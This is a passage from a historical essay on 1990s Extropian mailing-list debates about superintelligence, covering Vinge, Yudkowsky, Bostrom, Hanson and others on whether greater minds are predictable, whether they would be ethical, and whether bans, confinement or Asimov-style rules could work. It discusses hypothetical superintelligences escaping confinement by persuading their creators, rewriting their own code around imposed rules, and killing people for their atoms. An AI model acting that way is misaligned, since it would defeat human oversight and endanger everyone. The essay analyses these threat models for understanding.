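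So a process can be too large to represent in detail and still be simple overall, though size alone does not guarantee this. The molecules in a gas move almost independently, while the parts of a computer are arranged so that a single one can change the result. Thermodynamics can put a lower limit on the heat a computer gives off while playing chess, but it can't be used to predict the next move. A greater mind would probably be more like the computer than the gas. Nielsen showed that useful general laws are possible for processes nobody can follow. Whether there are such laws for superintelligence depends on how those minds work, which neither he nor Yudkowsky could know.

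### Universal explainers

Hanson mostly took Sullivan's side. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) argued that if the minds that matter most in the future were beyond human understanding, this would suggest "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". He said psychology, neuroscience and computer science already have many concepts for sorting minds, which people could use to imagine many possible ones. He expected predictions to fade into "a fog of possibilities", as they usually do, but didn't think this was a reason to stop looking. He admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

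In his answers to the colloquium, Vinge wrote that he did "not have any killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels, at least in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that greater minds would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him. He now imagined a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person, but whose "intuition" was extraordinarily good because an enormous amount of unconscious processing fed into its decisions. People could imagine being such a creature, since they too depend on mental processes they are not aware of, but they still might not be able to explain why its intuitions were right.

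The physicist David Deutsch later gave Sullivan's position a better foundation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he called people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. On this view, a greater mind could have more speed and memory, which people can also gain from machines, but it could not have a further kind of understanding. He thought that believing people could never explain some part of reality was little different from believing in magic.

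Deutsch's version avoids the problem of the dog with the tokens, because he asks whether people can find a good explanation, not whether they can carry out the steps. Shor's proof is an explanation in this sense. But nobody has proved that people can explain everything, whereas Turing did prove that his machine was universal. Deutsch's comparison with magic doesn't prove it either, because a fact can have a good, non-magical explanation that is too intricate for any human to grasp as a whole.

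His theory also implies that if nearly everybody is a universal explainer, nearly everybody could make new discoveries in quantum physics, given enough time and interest. DYEL's *Ted Chiang's Understand*, a podcast episode about a short story on superhuman intelligence, asks whether "the dumbest guy you know" could do so. Anyone who doubts it already believes that some people can never understand what others can, and so has less reason to think that the cleverest people could understand everything. Sullivan's thesis has the same difficulty, because he limited it to "undamaged" human beings without saying what counts as damage.

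### The simplicity barrier

Yudkowsky called his other obstacle the *simplicity barrier*. He argued that most of the complexity in human life comes from the way things happened to work out, and that a superintelligence could start again from nothing and would not keep an old arrangement just because it was there. This obstacle does not depend on greater minds being complicated.

People tend to imagine the future by taking the present and changing something. Yudkowsky thought this habit reflected their limited power and patience. Even programmers, who control their code completely, usually alter old programs instead of rewriting them. But when he had an important insight, he sometimes deleted hundreds of kilobytes of code because a few small files could do the same work. He expected minds with much greater insight and control to discard far more.

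He named three foundations that a superintelligence would remove:

- *Evolution.* Superintelligent design would do better, so bodies and minds would no longer have features that exist only because they once helped someone to survive and reproduce.
- *Macroscopic physics*, the behaviour of ordinary-sized objects. A basketball in flight contains septillions of particles that could be part of a quantum computer, and all they do is follow one simple curve. A superintelligence would simulate the ball and use the particles for something else.
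- *Game theory*, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Yudkowsky traced the social emotions, and with them most of human society, to this kind of situation. Superintelligences might have no conflicting goals or shortages. There might even be only one of them.

Almost every familiar thing depends on all three. Restaurants, for example, exist because evolution gave people bodies that need food, because heat changes meat and starch in useful ways, and because strangers can gain by trading. If none of this were still true, knowing a lot about restaurants would not help anyone predict what came next. As a test, Yudkowsky proposed that anyone making a claim about life after the Singularity should be able to explain it to a "blank-slate AI" that shares none of their assumptions.

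This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that take present conditions for granted. But it is a better reason to think the future would be unfamiliar than to think it would be unknowable. In his own list, Yudkowsky says that evolution will "definitely" go, that matter will become computers, and that nothing will look as if it had evolved. These are predictions about the world after the Singularity, and anyone can understand them. They would also pass his blank-slate test, since he derives them from physics and efficiency rather than from human customs.

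Sullivan had drawn a similar distinction in December 1996, when Yudkowsky claimed that a person from a few thousand years ago could not understand modern society. Sullivan replied that many adults from that time would be terribly confused, but a child from then would presumably grow up here like any other child. The adults would be confused because of what they had learned, not because of the limits of their brains. Losing the foundations of human life might leave people in the same position as those adults, but it would not show that they could never learn the new foundations.

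A superintelligence that could remove the limits on human understanding might also choose not to. Yudkowsky accepted that if it preserved people as they were, they would live much as before, behind one of his Zone Barriers, and the Singularity proper would remain incomprehensible to them. He did not think people could keep their old selves and also become more intelligent, because even a slight increase would wear away the emotions that make them want to stay the same. He asked what would be left of hope and fear in a mind that knew the exact probability of everything. The example is unconvincing, because a roulette player can know the exact odds and still hope to win.

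Yudkowsky ended by stating flatly that the Singularity "is beyond our comprehension". Shortly before, he had limited this claim to the internal processes of greater minds and allowed that it might not be true of their goals, though he thought his caveats were improbable.

### Predicting without understanding

Understanding something and predicting it are different abilities. Sailors could predict the tides long before Newton explained them. Meteorologists understand why storms form but cannot say where one will be in three months. People on the list often treated the two abilities as the same. Eugene Leitl, another Extropian, had trouble believing in a superintelligence that he could understand to any meaningful extent. If he could, Leitl wrote, "it wouldn't be an SI, or I would be its peer." In a related exchange, he said a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from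 a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

Two decades later, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned much the same thought into a proof. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argued that people cannot precisely and consistently predict which actions a more intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he reasoned, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. Since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concluded that no one could make such predictions.

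The proof rules out predicting every decision by reasoning alone, but not predicting some of them. A weak chess player can foresee that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen without being as good as the grandmaster. The proof also does not apply to someone who watches a faster copy of the same program, who could predict every decision without being clever. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, so his conclusion is much narrower than Vinge's "completely unknowable". Yudkowsky later emphasized the difference between predicting a mind's moves and predicting their outcome.

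Finney had already described what partial prediction might be like. On 21 July 1998 he took up the common comparison between people facing posthumans and insects facing people. The usual lesson is that insects do not understand people at all, so people will not understand posthumans. But insects may not understand anything in the human sense, so Finney considered what they can do. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, so its behaviour contains a rough model of the world. He then asked how well this model works when the world includes people.

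Butterflies avoid people, who sometimes try to catch them, as they avoid other large animals, and this works quite well. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done well for thousands of years by living close to people. None of these insects could predict an election, but they successfully predict the human behaviour that affects them. Finney concluded that people might likewise be able to work out some simple things about posthumans without coming close to appreciating their thoughts.

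The comparison is more comforting than it should be, because natural selection produced the insects' models over a very long time. Insects that misjudged people died, and the species improved. People dealing with a superintelligence for the first time would have no such history, and might not survive a serious mistake. Insects also fail badly when people do something new, such as using an insecticide, which a flea has no way to foresee.

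Hanson found another reason for concern in the same comparison. People kill ants mainly because they cannot tell ants anything. If they could offer ants a cup of syrup for cleaning the dust from a chalked area, he wrote, "we'd love ants", and the ants would have a secure future. Software is usually much stupider than ants, but programmers keep it in libraries and reuse it because they can give it instructions. Hanson thought people were flexible enough to take instructions from greater minds. If those minds found people useless, it would probably be because people could not do the work or because something else could do it more cheaply, in which case understanding the greater minds would not save anyone.

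Gerhard Kessell-Haak preferred to compare the gap between posthumans and people to the gap between people and chimpanzees, pointing out that chimpanzees have fairly complex social lives and a simple sense of self, which makes them more likely than insects to understand something about a greater mind. But both comparisons assume that insects, chimpanzees, people and posthumans belong on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues against treating intelligence as one linear quantity. It argues that even the most capable AI systems can be expected to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious to people, and that such failures do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

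If this is right, the question of how far a Power stands above a human being may have no single answer. People might understand such a mind well in some respects and hardly at all in others. This weakens the argument from dogs and goldfish, but it makes forecasting harder in one way, because people could not judge a system's general ability from its performance on one kind of task.

Yudkowsky came surprisingly close to Finney's position. After presenting the complexity barrier in "Singularity Analysis", he asked whether the behaviour of superintelligences that people could observe would be just as dense, or would follow a few simple rules that anyone could understand. He wrote that he "might even bet on the latter", because the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to be binary. He listed three:

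- whether superintelligences will still need to use matter and power efficiently, and so have a use for the atoms in people's bodies;
- whether they will consider people valuable;
- if they do, whether they will make people superintelligent without asking them.

The last question arises only if superintelligences value people, so there are six possible combinations of answers. Yudkowsky could say in a sentence or two what most of them would mean. If superintelligences need the atoms and do not value people, everyone dies. If they value people and will not force them to change, people can go on living as they are for as long as they choose. A person can understand each of these outcomes without understanding any of the thoughts of the minds that cause it. But to say which outcome is likely, a person would have to know what superintelligences will want.

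## Predicting the motives of minds that cannot be modelled

In 1996 Yudkowsky thought he knew what superintelligences would want. Two weeks after he announced an essay on the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than people, he assured the Extropians that the Powers would be ethical. Some Extropians took this for worship. Yudkowsky replied on 3 December that they could not have known how much he had thought about goals before making the claim. If he was right, people could predict that a greater mind would be ethical, the most important fact about it, while understanding almost nothing else about it.

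### The argument of December 1996

In steps, the argument in Yudkowsky's reply goes roughly like this:

1. A sufficiently intelligent mind questions all its goals.
2. Goals that turn out to have no justification lose their hold on it.
3. What is right is a matter of truth, and the truth is the same for every mind.
4. A Power will therefore find out what is right and do it.
5. Human lives have value.
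6. The Powers will therefore let people live.

Yudkowsky expected step 1 to be automatic for a mind one Perceptual Transcend above the human. He was more careful about step 2, writing that a Power would be ethical if the Meaning of Life, or his interim substitute for it, could override the Power's built-in goals. He had dropped this major condition by the end of the same message, where he wrote that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

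To support step 3, he considered the case where the Meaning is an experience such as pleasure. He argued that its justification would still apply to everyone, just as an explanation of consciousness has to apply to all minds. But an egoist could accept this and still hold that every mind should seek its own pleasure. That rule also applies to every mind, and a Power that followed it would have no reason to spare anyone.

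Yudkowsky gave no argument for step 5. He said that his belief in it was not entirely faith, but that he had not published the rest. He added that if human lives had no objective meaning, then "ethically speaking" he did not care whether the Powers used people for spare atoms. Sullivan answered, "I care." He also asked how Yudkowsky, who did not know what the Meaning was, could assume that a Power that found it would be ethical.

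Yudkowsky used "ethical" in two senses. He argued that Powers would be ethical in the sense of acting on the Meaning of Life, whatever that is. Step 4 does follow from the earlier steps in that sense, but such a Power might kill everyone. He took comfort from a different sense, something like kind and unwilling to kill. People would be safe with Powers that were ethical in this way, but steps 1 to 3 give no reason to expect any.

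### Ethical Powers and spare atoms

In September 1998, Yudkowsky told the list that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out taking people apart for their atoms. He had previously thought they would erase humanity only if its survival threatened them, but he now accepted that they might do it for efficiency alone. In "Singularity Analysis", he admitted that when he first called the Powers ethical, he "hadn't the faintest idea" what the word meant.

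So he kept the first four steps, stopped claiming to know the fifth, and could no longer support the sixth. He said he distrusted his earlier view, in which he would survive and become a Power himself, because it was "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". A welcome belief can still be true, but he had never published any other support for this one.

Yudkowsky said that extermination "may be the ethically correct thing to do" in a message that Paul Hughes, another list member, quoted in December 1998. He was willing to leave the decision to superintelligences even if he knew they would decide to kill everyone.

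In place of step 6 he now had his three questions about what superintelligences will want. He worked out the consequences as follows.

| Need resources? | Value people? | Upgrade by force? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not arise | They die |
| Yes | Yes | Either | They become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient; perhaps only the "valuable" part of them remains |
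| No | Yes | Yes | They become superintelligences |
| No | Yes | No | They live as software until they "grow up" |
| No | No | Does not arise | They probably get all the computing capacity they want, or are simply left with their atoms |

The second row is not fully settled. Yudkowsky also wrote, without mentioning resources, that if superintelligences valued people and would not force them, people would live as software until they grew up. If resources were short, efficiency might require upgrading people who had refused. He did not say whether efficiency would outweigh their refusal.

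The generous outcome in the last row rests on a different argument, that superintelligences that did not care about people might still give them capacity because doing so "encourages Singularities". This is close to the reasoning behind his Mortal/Singularity Compact.

Everyone dies in only one of the five rows, but Yudkowsky put no probabilities on the answers, so the number of rows does not show how likely death is. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, wrote that they changed "on a monthly basis", and concluded that he did not have the vaguest idea. He did not think he needed one, and told the list that his dedication to the Singularity was fairly unaffected by these probabilities varying between 0% and 90%.

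### Why arbitrary goals should lose

Yudkowsky remained much more confident that superintelligences would not keep arbitrary goals, such as those that evolution or a programmer had simply given them. In "Singularity Analysis" he argued that truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies, and that "questions of morality are questions of truth". An AI that keeps redesigning itself will test its goals repeatedly. It can derive a justified goal again after each redesign, but it has no way to do this for an arbitrary goal, which will not return if it is lost even once.

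Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that there is some point beyond which rational goals are *certain* to win, at least for any seed AI that people could design. He considered it "near-certain" that they would win even if losing remained possible, so his overall estimate that they would win was higher than 85%.

Yudkowsky assumed that intelligence would wear arbitrary goals away, and gave little thought to a mind that used its intelligence to protect them. If each redesign has a 1% chance of destroying an arbitrary goal, the goal has only about a 13% chance of surviving 200 redesigns. But a mind that wants something has a reason to check that it will still want it after the next redesign, and it should get better at checking as it becomes more intelligent. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every redesign, the goal has about a 98% chance of lasting forever.

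Yudkowsky cited as evidence a long tradition among more intelligent people of replacing evolution's goals with their own. He said he would not hesitate to give up his own arbitrary goals, and he mocked "futurian chocolateers", people who expected their superintelligent future selves to enjoy chocolate. But people who reject some evolved desires usually do so because of other evolved desires, such as curiosity or sympathy. They also start with similar brains, so their agreement is poor evidence about a mind with a different origin.

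In February 1999 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he had a "specific formal result". He imagined an AI starting with no goals. Let *p* be the probability that at least one goal has a value other than zero. If none does, every choice is worth nothing, so the expected value of a choice A is

p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(A)

where V(A) is what A is worth if something matters. Choice A is better than choice B whenever V(A) is greater than V(B), and the size of *p* makes no difference as long as it is above zero. The AI can therefore act as if something matters without believing that it does.

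This is sound but incomplete, because the AI still has to find V(A). For every possible goal that favours A, there is an opposite goal that favours B by the same amount, and without further information the two cancel. Yudkowsky answered that thinking about a goal generally helps to achieve it, so the AI would at least want to think about what matters. That would give it a reason to investigate, but nobody could predict from this what it would find.

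Alejandro Dubrovsky, a list member, had already asked how Yudkowsky could assume that discovering the meaning of life would be good. Yudkowsky replied that it was "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out whether life was good or bad and to act on the answer, but this only restated the assumption Dubrovsky had questioned.

### From ability to aim

Yudkowsky's belief that greater minds are incomprehensible does not automatically rule out this kind of argument. He had limited the claim to their inner processes, and people can know general facts about things they cannot picture. For example, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot foresee the grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict losing.

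A beginner can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat him because he knows the grandmaster wants to win. Yudkowsky was instead inferring a mind's goals from its capability. Someone who knows only that a woman is a very strong player cannot tell whether she will beat her small nephew or let him win.

In September 1998 the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick asked how any "limited mortal" could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary or illogical. He wrote that walking towards the horizon seems dangerous to people who think the world has an edge, until they learn it is a sphere. Yudkowsky answered that uncertainty was no excuse for putting whatever one liked into an AI. His reply concerned how to build an AI and did not explain how he could know what it would later reject.

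Two days later, Yudkowsky proposed testing whether a goal was arbitrary by asking if the AI could think of it "using nothing but pure logic". He used this test to reject Lorrey's suggestion that an AI should pursue its own long-term rational self-interest. But his own expectation is hard to reconcile with the test. Logic can reveal that a goal has no justification, but this gives a mind a reason to drop the goal only if it already cares about justification. Yudkowsky relied on that concern surviving the Singularity, although he expected nearly every human motive to disappear.

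His view of how an AI's goals would work also changed quickly. On 26 February 1999, two days after describing his formal result to Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1999) reported in *Comparative AI disasters* that he had just realised an AI might not need a goal system at all. He now thought that a goal was a way of storing a piece of reasoning so that the AI did not have to repeat it for every choice, and that a self-improving AI would probably replace this rather clumsy method early on. He wrote that he had been "flat wrong" to expect goal systems to last well into superintelligence.

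Yudkowsky tested the discovery on two imaginary AIs. The first, which he named after Bostrom, had the fixed initial goal of maximising joy. The second, his own design, worked out interim goals by reasoning. When the first AI replaced its goal system, it might treat the fixed goal as a leftover of the old method and discard it. The second could rebuild its goals because it had spread the reasons for them throughout its knowledge. Yudkowsky therefore thought his design would have survived his own mistake. He may be right, but he had been claiming to know the general shape of a superintelligence's motives, and by his own account he had got part of it wrong.

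By then the claim that the Powers would be ethical had become easier to reconcile with their incomprehensibility, because it predicted much less. In 1996 it had been a forecast that people would live, whereas "The Powers will do whatever is right" is compatible with every row of the table.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Bostrom, who was then at the London School of Economics, pressed Yudkowsky hardest on these points. On 4 December 1998 Bostrom denied that people know nothing about moral truth. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know this, but he gave at least a 90% probability that such torture was "not right" and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer.

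If Bostrom was right, people could say something about what an ethical Power would do, and they might know the value of human life. They would then have to take that value into account before creating any Powers. Bostrom thought it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if this dramatically improved everyone's chances of surviving it. Yudkowsky answered that if saving people was the moral thing to do, superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning, so people could leave the task to them. This misses Bostrom's point about timing, because a superintelligence cannot postpone its own creation. Yudkowsky's actual reason for hurrying was that delay gave humanity more time to destroy itself.

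He conceded that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", and saw no way to find out "short of trying it". Bostrom thought it quite possible that morality would not bind them. In a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December, Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but whether it is motivated to act accordingly "is a different question". Bostrom (1998) added the next day that a superintelligence could work out people's moral system, even one they had never spelled out, but would still need a desire to live by it.

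David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. Bostrom later named the version about artificial minds the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, in principle, a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. If the thesis is true, step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument fails even if moral truths exist and every Power knows them.

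Yudkowsky replied as a moral realist, someone who holds that moral questions have true answers whatever anyone thinks of them. Yudkowsky (1998) compared choosing the wrong goal to having a hallucination. He thought that goals correspond to something real, much as the things people see usually correspond to physical objects. A mind that saw better would presumably make fewer mistakes. But Yudkowsky also wrote that in the space of moral choices "We have no perceptions," in a passage that Dan Fabulich, another list member, quoted four days later. If people cannot perceive moral facts, the comparison with sight is not much help.

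It also skips the step that Bostrom questioned. A successful con man may understand honesty very well, and he uses this knowledge to seem honest without hallucinating.

A realist can try to link moral knowledge to motivation through *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. On this view, the con man knows what other people call right but has not judged it to be right himself. That may be true of moral judgement, but a superintelligence might then know a great deal about how people use the word "right" without ever making such judgements. Even if it did make them, and was somewhat motivated to act on them, it might still do something else it wanted more.

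A better reply is that the final goals people would want a superintelligence to have are probably too complex for anyone to write down, so it would have to learn them. Learning what to want looks a lot like reasoning about what is worth wanting, which gives the machine at least some reason to think about ethics and might lead it to discover what is right. However, a machine that set out to learn what its makers wanted would be studying its makers, and could correctly conclude that they wanted something wrong.

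The independence objection also has limits. A brilliant mind could have an arbitrary goal, but that does not make such minds likely or mean that the goal would last. Yudkowsky's argument about redesign mainly concerned whether the goal would last, so he could accept Bostrom's distinction and still bet that arbitrary goals would not. In his reply of 6 December, though, he was no longer certain even of that. He wrote that he hoped and prayed an AI's development would converge on the correct answers, because if it did not, he had no idea where it would end up.

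### How he gave it up

Yudkowsky abandoned the view gradually. In December 1998 Dubrovsky suggested that moral answers might be real but differ from one observer to another, which Yudkowsky thought possible but less plausible. By March 1999 Yudkowsky said he had "decoupled" his design for an AI's goals from objective morality. The AI would assume only that one of its options was "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI" after that phrase if they wished. An option that is correct only to the AI might be no good to anyone else. In November 2000 Yudkowsky admitted that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about making AI friendly, mostly because he had assumed objective morality by default, and said he had since got over this.

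Eight years later, Yudkowsky (2008) gave a much fuller account in a series of blog posts beginning in mid-September. *My Childhood Death Spiral* traces the belief to his upbringing. His parents told him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence, and he decided that anyone who said so did not understand intelligence. When someone later objected that being intelligent has nothing to do with being good, he thought they were making the same mistake. He had used his intelligence to develop his own code of ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. He therefore concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality". The chimpanzee example shows that some moral thinking requires intelligence, but not that intelligence is enough to make a mind moral.

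In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs how he used to answer people who feared that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He thought they were saying either that this would be right or that nothing was right, in which case they had no grounds for objecting. He had left out the possibility that it would be wrong and the superintelligence would do it anyway. He says he had thought of "should" as a kind of pure compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. Bostrom had made nearly the same criticism at the time.

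According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with what looked like a minor flaw. Some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky did not want him to fund something he would regret. So Yudkowsky began to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not derive their own motives from pure logic. For the first time, he had to think about morality as something a programmer would have to specify in detail.

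These posts are good evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 2008 but weaker evidence of what he thought earlier. He warns that memory is fallible, and he had not checked his old writings because rereading them was "too much pain". He says that in 2000 he was much the same in most respects as in 1997, which leaves out his change of mind about survival in 1998 and the decoupling of March 1999. The message of November 2000 confirms that he had relied on objective morality and had started to work on the problem by then. But in it he wrote as if he had already got over the mistake, whereas in 2008 he described 2000 as the start of a process that took years.

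Yudkowsky eventually took Bostrom's side completely. In a later exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he listed the claims behind his fear of AI, beginning with the orthogonality thesis. AIs are "not automatically nice", he wrote, and "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed with the first statement but found the second too full of jargon to judge. Yudkowsky's next claim was that an AI built to make paperclips could hurt people without hating them, because it could use their atoms to make more paperclips.

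## Vinge's options for human survival and Yudkowsky's answers

Vinge subtitled his 1993 essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", but he rejected most of the ways of surviving that he considered. He expected that governments would fail to stop the technology and that its makers would fail to contain it. He then looked for things that people might still influence, and ended with a hope that he partly doubted. Yudkowsky never answered the essay point by point, and his views are spread across his essays, his list messages and "The Plan to Singularity". He shared several of Vinge's conclusions, sometimes for quite different reasons, and he changed his mind about the choice between improving people and building AI.

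### Banning the technology

Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

This is convincing for the small steps, since a firm or an army that refuses better software will tend to lose to one that accepts it. It is less convincing for the last step, because Vinge also believed that nobody could control a greater mind. If so, whoever built one would gain no lasting advantage, and a government that understood this would have a reason to stop even if its rivals did not. But nobody may know which step is the last. Vinge thought the event might surprise even the researchers, who would believe they were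 only "tweaking some parameters".

Yudkowsky agreed that a ban on AI would probably fail, and he planned to resist one. In the *Plan*, he tells supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that pass. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue, and he expected smaller measures, such as an end to government funding or rules on public disclosure. If the laws became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China, and he wanted copies of its materials stored offshore. Contributors could also go underground and submit encrypted code anonymously. He saw a slight chance that this readiness to leave would deter legislators, since a ban would only drive the industry out of their country.

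Vinge had predicted that competition would defeat bans, and Yudkowsky was turning the prediction into a tactic. But he took "crippling legislation" seriously enough to drop his plan of running the final program across the Internet, so he believed that laws could at least hinder a project like his. Laws that only hinder such projects can still delay them, and Bostrom had argued in 1998 that delay might be worthwhile. Yudkowsky eventually came to agree, and in 2023 he called for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems.

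### Confinement

Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine transhuman devices with physical barriers or rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge replied with the example of a fast-thinking prisoner, who would have years of subjective time to find a way out.

Yudkowsky also thought that confinement would fail, but for a different reason. Vinge had stressed how fast a confined superintelligence would be, while Yudkowsky thought that it could persuade its creators to release it because its mind would be much better than theirs. On 24 November 1999 he told the Extropians he was "almost certain" that a superintelligence could get out simply by communicating with its creators. He added that the question was irrelevant because an unconfined superintelligence was easier to build and he planned to build one, so he "or someone else" would do so before anyone built a confined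 one.

Yudkowsky's argument from competition is odd because he was one of the competitors. He could not stop other people from skipping confinement, but he cited his own intention to skip it as evidence that it was futile. He also assumed that confinement would delay an unrestrained superintelligence by only a few years. That may be so, but neither his argument nor Vinge's applies well to an AI that is still below human level. A seed AI starts below that level, and its makers might learn a good deal by studying it in isolation before it surpassed them.

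### Rules built into the mind

The best-known proposal for built-in rules is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He introduced them in the 1942 story "Runaround", according to *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a web page by a reader who works with robots. A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. It must also protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

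Vinge called the Asimov dream "a wonderful one". He described a willing slave with 1,000 times a person's abilities, which could grant that person's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. But he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so people competing with one another would favour the more dangerous kind.

Yudkowsky objected that the rules would not work. On 3 December 1996 he warned that Laws of Robotics could backfire "in a major, major way". A law strong enough to bind a Power might prevent it from doing right, which at the time he expected it to do on its own.

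Yudkowsky (1998) soon gave a more technical version in "Coding a Transhuman AI", which he announced, half-finished, in *SITE* on 7 September. Its "Prime Directive" was that programmers must never let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals enter an AI. He used the term *coercion* for a rule that programmers impose on an AI and that the AI could not have reached by its own reasoning.

Dan Fabulich summarised the case against coercions for the list in November 1999. If a programmer writes a rule against harming people, the AI can rewrite its own code, so the programmer needs more code to stop it from changing the rule, then more to stop it from ignoring that code, and so on. Fabulich quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion in "Coding" that coercions spread through the system until they either reduce the AI "to idiocy" or break down under accumulated errors and contradictions. Managing them would take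 a considerably more intelligent AI.

Yudkowsky also appealed to the *halting problem*. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and later results extend this to most other questions about what programs do. An AI therefore cannot check every conceivable change to its code against a rule, but it could limit itself to changes it can show to be safe. It would then improve more slowly, which brings back Vinge's worry that less cautious rivals would overtake it.

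Vinge and Yudkowsky partly agreed, since a machine reduced to idiocy by its rules is an extreme case of Vinge's less able machine. But the prediction that the rules would break down was Yudkowsky's own. If he was right, the world would not be safe even if everyone agreed on every rule, whereas Vinge's argument left open that strict rules could work if everyone used them, so a treaty would help if people could enforce it. By November 1999 Yudkowsky was using Vinge's reason as well. After saying that somebody would build a superintelligence without confinement, he added that the "same thing goes for Asimov Laws".

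Damien Broderick thought Yudkowsky was attacking Laws that nobody believed in, least of all Asimov, who had used them to generate stories. On 11 September 1998 Yudkowsky answered with a passage in which Asimov says that people in artificial intelligence sometimes told him the Laws would be a good guide. Yudkowsky was also worried about investors, marketers and managers. Broderick had recommended John Sladek's comic novels about robots that escape their restraints. Yudkowsky found them very funny but thought readers would wrongly conclude that robots need stronger restraints. He believed the restraints themselves would drive an AI insane. Three days later he ruled out basic rules of any kind, even one "to serve the truth".

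A list member named Ross Finlayson pointed out a gap in this position. He agreed that a mad AI would be unpredictable and that nobody should want one. But he imagined a sane AI that needed more computers and was competing with people for resources. It might correctly conclude that it would be better off without humans, who were using so much useful steel for their cars, and eliminate them. He therefore wanted programmers to heavily reinforce the preservation of humanity. Asimov's Laws may be a poor way to do that, but the Prime Directive would not have stopped the AI in his example, because it makes no mistake of fact or logic.

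### Extinction, servitude and Good's rule

After dismissing prevention, confinement and rules, Vinge asked how bad the post-human era could be and answered, "pretty bad". The human race might become extinct, but he was not sure this was the most frightening possibility. He thought a world of greater minds would still have uses for minds of about human ability, inside machines or as parts of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but so single-minded that they would belong in a mental hospital today. These minds might be the closest thing left to humanity, even if none were flesh and blood.

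Yudkowsky took extinction seriously from 1998, but he did not include servitude among the outcomes he worked out in "Singularity Analysis". This is most likely because he believed superintelligences would design everything from scratch, in which case they would have no use for a mind with human habits and limits. Vinge pictured a strongly superhuman mind as a society of lesser ones, some of them very competent. Yudkowsky came closest to the fear of servitude when he wrote that perhaps only the "valuable" part of people would remain.

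Yudkowsky even wanted something similar to what Vinge dreaded, though with a task of his own choosing. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) complained that people get bored, tired and frustrated, and wrote that it would be nice to concentrate on a single task for the rest of his life without burning out.

Vinge took a little comfort from the *Meta-Golden Rule*, an idea he attributed to I. J. Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find the source, and asked his readers for help. Most of his friends did not believe in the rule because the benefit of following it is so hard to state. Someone who treats an equal well can hope for the same in return, but an inferior may have nothing to offer, and the superior may never learn how anyone behaved. Vinge thought that if people could follow the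 rule anyway, this would be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in the universe.

Yudkowsky does not seem to have discussed the rule between 1996 and 2000. His closest proposal is the Mortal/Singularity Compact, which does offer a payoff. Superintelligences would give their makers a quintillionth of their capacity, which matches the share of species that could check on them first. Giving up a quintillionth of everything is only just worth it to avoid a one-in-a-quintillion chance of losing everything.

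But a suspicious species could only refuse to create the next superintelligence, which would not harm one that already exists. The Compact therefore works only among superintelligences that care whether others are created, or that think of their own choice as deciding what all of them do. It also applies only to how greater minds behave, while Good's rule applies to people now.

### Amplification or AI

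Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier road to superhumanity than AI alone. He reasoned that the hardest problems in developing a human mind are already solved in humans, so building on people ought to be easier than working out what people are and then making machines with all the same qualities. He also cited two biological theories in which new forms of life grow out of older ones. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms is the great driving force of evolution.

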